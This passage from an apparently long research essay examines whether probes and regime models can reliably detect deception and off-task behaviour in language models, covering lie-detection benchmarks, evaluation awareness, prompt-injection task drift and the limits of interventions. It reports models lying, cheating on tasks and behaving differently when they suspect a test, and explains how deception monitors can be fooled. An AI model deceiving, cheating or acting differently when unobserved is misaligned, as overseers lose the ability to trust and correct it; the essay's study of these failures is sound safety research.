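| Classifier based on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained networks, so it tended to rank lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary chat was in the wrong place to separate them. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only answers whose reasoning revealed the belief.

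They also used a prompt to give the same kind of secret to networks that had not been fine-tuned. The first probe was again near chance, so it detects this type of lie poorly even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop.

Cooney and colleagues report that detectors of the first and third kinds were near chance in many settings of Liars' Bench. They also found wrong labels in one of the benchmark's settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds that detectors often fail to transfer from one type of lie to another, especially if the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

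Fine-tuning can also make regimes look much easier to separate than they are. Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each of five networks on correct answers and another on incorrect ones (*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*). Probes distinguished the copies almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.9997). But fine-tuning left a recognizable trace whatever the data contained, and the honesty direction's performance fell to near chance when the questions were reworded. Pooling activations from both copies would therefore probably create two false regimes, one per copy.

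### Characters who believe falsehoods

Role-play lets researchers separate truth from other properties of an answer. von Klinski and colleagues had three networks play 15 characters, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers. At first, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. They then placed both the true and false answers after the same character prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of the honest-or-dishonest-instruction probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the false answer as more honest.

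One reason seems to be that true answers usually also follow instructions. In one test, the prompt asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem in square brackets, but the wrong answer was in square brackets and the correct one was in parentheses. Every earlier probe except one scored the wrong answer higher, and the exception generally scored false answers above true ones. So when such a probe identifies a regime as honest, the model might only be following instructions.

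von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe with added examples in which the instructions required a wrong answer. It reached 0.976 with the shared character prompt and passed all three of their tests for such confusions. However, there are probably more of these confusions. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three tests but scored only 0.171 with the shared prompt.

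In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) use characters to build the probe itself. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer ten questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, and an ordinary assistant. They averaged the activations for each character and found the directions in which the averages varied most. The main direction cleanly separated deceptive from honest characters, with the assistant near the honest ones.

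This "persona axis" also transferred to five deception datasets, three of them from Liars' Bench, without further training. In most cases, probes that used only the top three directions generalized better to other datasets than probes on the full activations, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. The results also held in a larger network, with 8 billion parameters.

Mahadik and Skapars picked characters from opposite extremes and averaged 20 answers for each, so the clean separation isn't evidence of two modes. If answers by a deceptive and an honest character differ by one standard deviation along some direction, the AUROC is 0.76 for single answers and 0.999 for averages of 20 independent answers.

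The datasets for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell into two groups, and probes transferred poorly between them. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether such groups are distinct states of the network or artifacts of how they built the axis. Deception may not be a single state either. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites Natarajan and colleagues as showing that different types of deception can have different representations.

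### When the network suspects a test

Nearly all labels come from tests, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in pre-release testing, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit, which examined the model's internals, linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5.

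If a network's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior, a probe for honesty may detect suspicion instead. Suppose the network suspects a test in 90% of its honest answers and 30% of its deceptive ones. A probe that reads only suspicion would have a balanced accuracy of 0.8. In real use, the network might suspect a test in only 2% of its honest answers, and the same probe would label the other 98% deceptive.

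If the network suspects a test almost every time, the problem is instead that the labeled data contain almost no examples of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. At a rate of 96%, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, the presence or absence of suspicion could produce an AUROC of at most 0.54, though the strength of the suspicion could still vary and explain more.

The effect of test awareness on behavior seems to depend on what the model is told the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling them they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right or the wrong purpose of the test shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

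*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative, on the effect of adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the sentence, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the previous version's cheating rate barely changed. The sentence also hinted at the benchmark's purpose, so the two findings may be compatible.

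Researchers can label suspicion separately and compare honest and deceptive answers with equal levels of suspicion. They also need labeled answers from real use, which are much harder to get.

### Off-task behavior

Off-task answers are easier to recognize, because anyone can compare an answer with the request. In 2024, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues studied a security problem in which a user asks a network to summarize a document that contains its own instruction, such as to reveal a password. They call it task drift when the network follows the new instruction, although the change may be sudden.

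They recorded the activation at the last token twice, once after the user's request and once after the document, and trained a linear classifier on the difference. It detected the inserted instructions almost perfectly, including kinds of attack not in its training data. Subtracting the earlier activation removes much of what is specific to the user's request, which probably helps the classifier generalize.

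The labels recorded whether the document contained an instruction, not whether the network followed it. A network can detect an instruction without acting on it. To find an off-task regime, a researcher would need to label the sentences the network writes and check whether the score rises when the network leaves the task and falls when it returns. The activations may also look quite different when the network drifts off-task in the middle of a long answer with no competing instruction.

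### Can consistency replace labels?

If labels are so hard to get, it would help to find the direction of truth without them. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2022, called contrast-consistent search. For each yes-or-no question, they make two texts, one ending in "yes" and one in "no", and record their activations $x^+$ and $x^-$. They subtract the average of each group, so that the words "yes" and "no" don't give the answer away. They then train a probe $p$, whose output lies between 0 and 1, to minimize the average of

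$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is small if the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second rules out the trivial solution of outputting 0.5 every time.

Even when the method works, someone still has to decide which of its two groups of answers is the true one, because swapping the two answers to every question leaves the loss at the same minimum.

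Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that the problem is much worse. Take any property $h(q)$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question mentions geometry. Let the probe output

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q).$$

The two outputs add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero. A probe that labels every geometry question "yes" therefore satisfies the objective as well as one that labels every question correctly.

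The proof allows any function as a probe. Burns and colleagues used linear probes, which can only represent properties that are linearly readable from the activations, but this restriction doesn't solve the problem in practice. When Farquhar and colleagues added one of two random words to each question, the method learned to tell the words apart. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it learned her opinion. This is a particular problem for detecting deception, because a method meant to find what the network believes could instead find what a character in the text believes.

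Regime models have the same weakness, since a regime of geometry problems can persist and fit as well as a deceptive one.

### Two groups or two ends of a scale

Even a perfect probe with perfect labels doesn't establish two regimes. Suppose deceptiveness is a single continuous quantity that follows a bell curve, and a judge calls every answer above the middle deceptive. If the probe's score also follows a bell curve and has a correlation $\rho$ with this quantity, then

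$$\text{AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{\sqrt2}.$$

For $\rho = 0.9$, the AUROC is 0.94, even though the scale has no gap. If the judge also sets aside the middle third of the answers as ambiguous, the AUROC rises to 0.99. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues left out ambiguous answers when they compared honest and deceptive ones, including 324 of the 1,329 trading reports. Their AUROC of 0.999 on the remaining reports is therefore compatible with either a continuous scale or two separate modes.

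Two real regimes can have a lower AUROC than that. If their scores follow bell curves of equal width and size, with means two standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.92. The combined distribution then has only one peak, because a second appears only when the means are further apart.

A gap between two groups of scores would be better evidence of discrete modes, but only under certain conditions:

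- The answers must be unselected, with the ambiguous ones left in.
- They must be new to the probe. Llama 3.3 70B's activations have 8,192 coordinates, so a linear probe can generally separate a thousand training answers perfectly even if coin tosses determined their labels.
- The score must be the probe's raw output, not a probability squeezed toward 0 and 1.
- The gap should appear among many answers to the same prompt. Otherwise, two kinds of prompt could produce it.

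Changes in a probe's score over time provide a further test. If a network has discrete modes, the score should jump between the groups within a sentence or so, rarely stop in between, and then stay in the new group for longer than a continuing topic would explain. Averaging the scores over a whole answer hides these patterns. The detector in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) asks unrelated follow-up questions, and its scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with how likely a network was to lie later in the conversation. That suggests a lasting disposition to lie, although the disposition could be a matter of degree.

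Labels can help here too. If the regime alone determines whether an answer is deceptive, answers with higher scores should be no more likely to be deceptive than others that clearly belong to the same regime. If the probability of deception still rises with the score within each regime, the regimes are probably sections of a continuous scale.

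## What interventions on the model can settle

A researcher who has a language model's weights can change an activation at any sentence, rerun the network from there, and so test a regime directly. If the regime is a real state of the network, then once it is known, the earlier text shouldn't help predict the future behavior being studied. Putting the network into the regime should also change that behavior in the way the fitted model predicts.

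### Does the regime make the earlier text irrelevant?

While a network writes, the text so far determines the probability of every possible next sentence. The growing text is therefore a Markov chain, with a separate state for every possible text. A regime model merges these states into a few groups $B_1,\dots,B_K$. The merged process is itself a Markov chain, whatever the starting distribution, only if

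$$\sum_{y \in B_j} P(x,y) = \sum_{y \in B_j} P(x',y)$$

for any two texts $x$ and $x'$ in the same group and for every group $B_j$. In other words, all texts in a regime must have the same chance of leading to each regime next. Mathematicians call this condition strong lumpability. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives the theorem, due to Kemeny and Snell, that it is both necessary and sufficient.

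*Software in the natural world* (2024) also defines weak lumpability, which requires the merged process to be a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution. For a language model, the starting distribution is the researcher's mix of prompts. Regimes that are only weakly lumpable can therefore form a Markov chain on one mix of prompts but not on another.

Suppose a random half of a network's on-task sentences contain a contradiction. The next sentence is off-task 18% of the time after a contradiction and 2% of the time otherwise. The average is 10%, so the on-task regime persists with probability 0.9. Let the off-task regime have the same persistence. The regimes then form an exact first-order Markov chain, because earlier regimes carry no information about whether the latest sentence contains a contradiction. The checks for a first-order chain by Harrasse and colleagues use only the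 regime labels, so this chain would pass them even though the text helps predict the next regime.

Resampling from the network would show whether the earlier text still affects what comes next once the regime is known. The researcher picks 200 sentences that the regime model, given the text up to that point, confidently assigns to the on-task regime. The researcher then samples 100 next sentences after each and counts how many are off-task. Someone has to judge this from the sentences themselves, since using the regime model would be circular. If the regime made the earlier text irrelevant, the 200 off-task frequencies would differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. In this example, it would be about 8.5 points.

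A regime that fails this test can still be useful. In the example, an off-task sentence is followed by another with 90% probability, and the regime explains 98% of the variation in the probability that the next sentence is off-task. Almost any regime will fail an exact test if the researcher samples enough continuations, because few texts have exactly the same consequences. It is more informative to compare how much of the variation the regime explains with how much a continuous score or the position in the answer explains.

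In a Markov-switching model, the future depends on both the regime and the current compressed vector, so the researcher should compare texts with similar vectors. The regime adds information only if it improves on predictions of the behavior made from the vector alone.

### Setting the regime

A researcher can set the regime by overwriting the activation of a sentence in regime 1 with one recorded in regime 2, then sample continuations. A good control is to use an activation from a different text in regime 1 instead. If only the regime matters for the chosen behavior, this swap should not change that behavior.

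The fitted model also predicts how long the effect lasts. With two regimes, each with a persistence of 0.9, setting regime 2 instead of regime 1 raises the probability of regime 2 by 80 percentage points after one sentence, 33 points after five and 11 after ten. But a continuous quantity that shrinks by a fifth with each sentence would produce the same average decline.

Researchers can distinguish discrete regimes from a continuous quantity by looking at individual continuations after a push. If the regimes are real, each continuation keeps the new behavior in full until it abruptly drops it, some after one sentence and others after twenty. If the quantity is continuous, the effect fades in all of them together. With discrete regimes, a push of half the size should either fail or switch the network completely, whereas with a continuous quantity it would typically have a partial effect in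 every continuation.

If nothing changes, the regime may still be real. Later tokens can draw on the original text through activations the researcher did not change. Those activations can restore the old regime. Replacing activations at several layers, or rewriting the last few sentences, would be a stronger intervention.

### Swapping labels in the fitted model

Harrasse and colleagues' state-swap test, which they call a causal intervention, changes only the fitted model, not the network. They randomly reassigned the fitted dynamics among the regimes 50 times and measured how well the fitted model predicted the next compressed activation. The fit dropped substantially for every network family and benchmark, and more in later layers. They conclude that the regimes are distinct dynamical modes rather than spurious clusters.

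Any partition whose pieces have different fitted maps would show such a drop, including one that cuts a smooth curve into pieces. For example, fitting one straight line to each half of the earlier parabola gives an $R^2$ of 0.84. If we exchange the two lines, $R^2$ falls to −12.6, because each line slopes the wrong way for its new half.

### Steering on problems selected for failure

Harrasse and colleagues also intervened on two base networks, steering them toward the dynamics of their reasoning-trained counterparts. Every 20 tokens, their program did the following:

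1. It assigned the current activation to the nearest regime of the reasoning-trained network.
2. It looked up the most likely next regime.
3. It multiplied the odds of that regime by about 3,000 and calculated how this changed the predicted next vector.
4. It pushed the activation in the corresponding direction. The length of the push didn't depend on the size of the predicted change.

They tested this on problems that the base network had failed in all eight attempts, and gave the steered network eight attempts at each. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows the success rate per attempt that an unsteered network would need to solve the same share of problems in eight new attempts, if all the problems in each row were equally hard.

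| Network | Benchmark | Problems | Solved with steering | Matching success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 50 | 60% | 10.8% |
| | MATH-500 | 49 | 24% | 3.4% |
| | SVAMP | 27 | 22% | 3.1% |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 30 | 46% | 7.4% |
| | MATH-500 | 50 | 33% | 4.9% |
| | MMLU-Pro | 49 | 28% | 4.0% |

The unsteered networks score zero in the paper only because of how the researchers selected the problems. A network that solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of its attempts will fail eight times in a row on 66% of such problems. If it gets eight new attempts at each of those, it will solve 34% of them without steering.

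The expected share is higher if some of the selected problems are easier and the network failed them by chance. For example, if its success rates on a benchmark's problems were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, then with eight new attempts at each problem it would solve 47% of those it had failed eight times. The steered Llama-8B solved about the same share on GSM8K.

The obvious comparison is a second set of unsteered attempts at the same problems. A comparison with a steering vector of the same length in a random direction would also be useful. Harrasse and colleagues report neither. The 60% for Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K is higher than the figure in either of these examples, so steering may have helped there, but we can't tell from the published figures.

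Even a real improvement would be weak evidence about regimes, because the program rarely pushed the network toward a different regime. When a regime is more than 50% likely to continue, the most likely next regime is the current one. The reasoning-trained versions had average staying probabilities well above 50%, so most pushes were probably toward the regime the network was already in.

The pushes also took place at what the paper lists as the networks' final layers. If they changed the last layer's output, as seems likely, they could directly affect only the choice of the next token. Steering would then only change the odds for one token in 20, and any effect on later tokens would come through the generated text.

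Successful steering also would not show that the direction used was special. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) reports that, for several models and traits, perturbations perpendicular to the original steering vectors worked nearly as well as the vectors themselves. This is possible because many different changes to an activation can have the same effect on the output.

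### Pruning unpromising answers

In a more practical experiment, Harrasse and colleagues used regimes to decide which answers a reasoning-trained network should finish. They estimated how strongly each regime was associated with wrong answers. The network then wrote the first quarter of four answers, and a program kept the highest-scoring one. The score combined a measure of quality from the encoder with the value and likelihood of the regime transitions, minus a penalty for time spent in regimes associated with failure. The network finished that answer and wrote some more, and the program chose among the results.

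This beat majority voting in 11 of 12 combinations of network and benchmark, and the average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, one or the other would win at least 11 times about 0.6% of the time. The largest gain, 12.5 points for Qwen-14B on SVAMP, is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the accuracy of majority voting there had a standard deviation of 21.7 points.

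The results are good evidence that the score is useful. They don't show how much of that usefulness comes from the regimes, since the score also includes the encoder's measure of quality. They also can't show that these are the right regimes. If we split a regime associated with failure into two with the same failure rate, the penalty would be the same for every answer. A continuous measure of how well the solution is going might work just as well. To test this, one could replace the regimes with such a measure, or with arbitrary clusters of activations, and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

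### Many explanations can pass the same test

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three kinds of claims about a network's internals. Applied to regimes, they would be:

- Regime 2 is more common in deceptive answers. Recordings are enough to support this.
- Setting regime 2 makes deception more common. This requires an intervention.
- This particular answer would have been honest if the network had not been in regime 2. This is a counterfactual, and it also requires assumptions about what stays the same.

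To find out what a model would have written if one activation had been different, a researcher could change that activation and rerun the prompt with the same random numbers for choosing tokens. But the result can depend on how the program converts random numbers into tokens, which is separate from the network.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They also point out that if changing a component changes a behavior, this shows one way to produce the change, but other components might produce it too.

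In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues examined a network small enough for them to list its possible explanations. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that each computed the function perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 536 valid interpretations as a series of logic gates.

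They also took two algorithms for the same function and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. A match was perfect if replacing the neurons' values affected the output exactly as replacing the corresponding step of the algorithm would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even a perfect match under this kind of intervention did not single out one explanation. They then trained more networks of various sizes. None had exactly one circuit interpretation, and larger networks had far more. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations.

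Larger networks trained on ordinary text have the same problem. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits with little overlap that could work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Each of two sets of roughly 1,200 connections, less than 4% of the total, solved this task on its own with 100% accuracy, although the sets shared only 96 connections. Removing either set reduced accuracy to about 46%, even though most of the other set was still in place. So even if a circuit can do a task on its own and removing it ruins performance, it may not be the only circuit that can do the task.

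In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026), Yavuz intervened on all 4,096 subsets of each tested group of 12 neurons in small pretrained models. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying the 12 neurons' activations from a question about who the main character is changed the answer from Scar, which is correct, to Simba. Across similar questions, this kind of change succeeded in 10 of 11 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Random neurons never had this effect. But in 3 of the successful cases for Qwen, 7 for Llama and 7 for Gemma, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the model's preference.

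Yavuz also found that setting 12 neurons to zero in a smaller Qwen model reduced its preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons, the usual control, had almost no effect. A stricter control replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, and this also had almost no effect. The neurons' activations were nearly constant across questions, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. Similarly, a push toward a "deceptive" regime could change behavior more than a random push does without carrying anything specific to deception. Researchers should therefore also use activations from honest answers on similar subjects as a control.

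*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating the analysis on networks with random weights as another control. The title refers to a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard methods, found activity that seemed to respond to human emotions. In one of the paper's tests, probes on every layer of the language model BERT recognized the sentiment of film reviews much better than chance, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those obtained on 100 copies of the network with random weights.

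To apply this to regimes, a researcher would run the same answers through randomized copies of the network and repeat the whole analysis. If similar regimes appear, training didn't create them, and they probably reflect the text or the method. Twenty copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

### How to respond when explanations tie

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well. In the earlier example, where two and three regimes fit equally well, a researcher could report that the network alternates between on-task and off-task stretches, but that the data don't determine how many regimes the off-task stretches contain. This is easy when the tied explanations are known, but nobody can list all the explanations that fit real activations about equally well.

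Another response is to narrow the question. Allowing fewer kinds of explanation can help, but the report should state that restriction as an assumption. Testing fewer kinds of intervention doesn't help, because it only lets more explanations pass. It may be better to seek a less detailed answer. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting answers into two classes requires much less precise knowledge of a representation than editing a single fact does. Someone who wants to flag off-task answers needs a score that separates them from the others, and doesn't need to know the number of regimes.

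A pragmatist would accept any explanation that predicts the effects of interventions. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable if researchers state what the explanation is for. Joshi and colleagues object that success on one set of tests carries over to new situations only if the tests have ruled out explanations that would fail there.

In the parabola example, the six straight lines and the true curve differ by less than 0.02 between −1 and 1, so interventions within that range could hardly distinguish them. If a push moves the first coordinate to 2, however, the curve predicts a value of 4 for the second, while the nearest line predicts 2.6. This difference doesn't matter to a forecaster who never leaves the tested range. It can matter for a deception monitor, because the network may behave differently when it doesn't classify its input as a test, and two models that agree on every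 laboratory intervention may disagree there.
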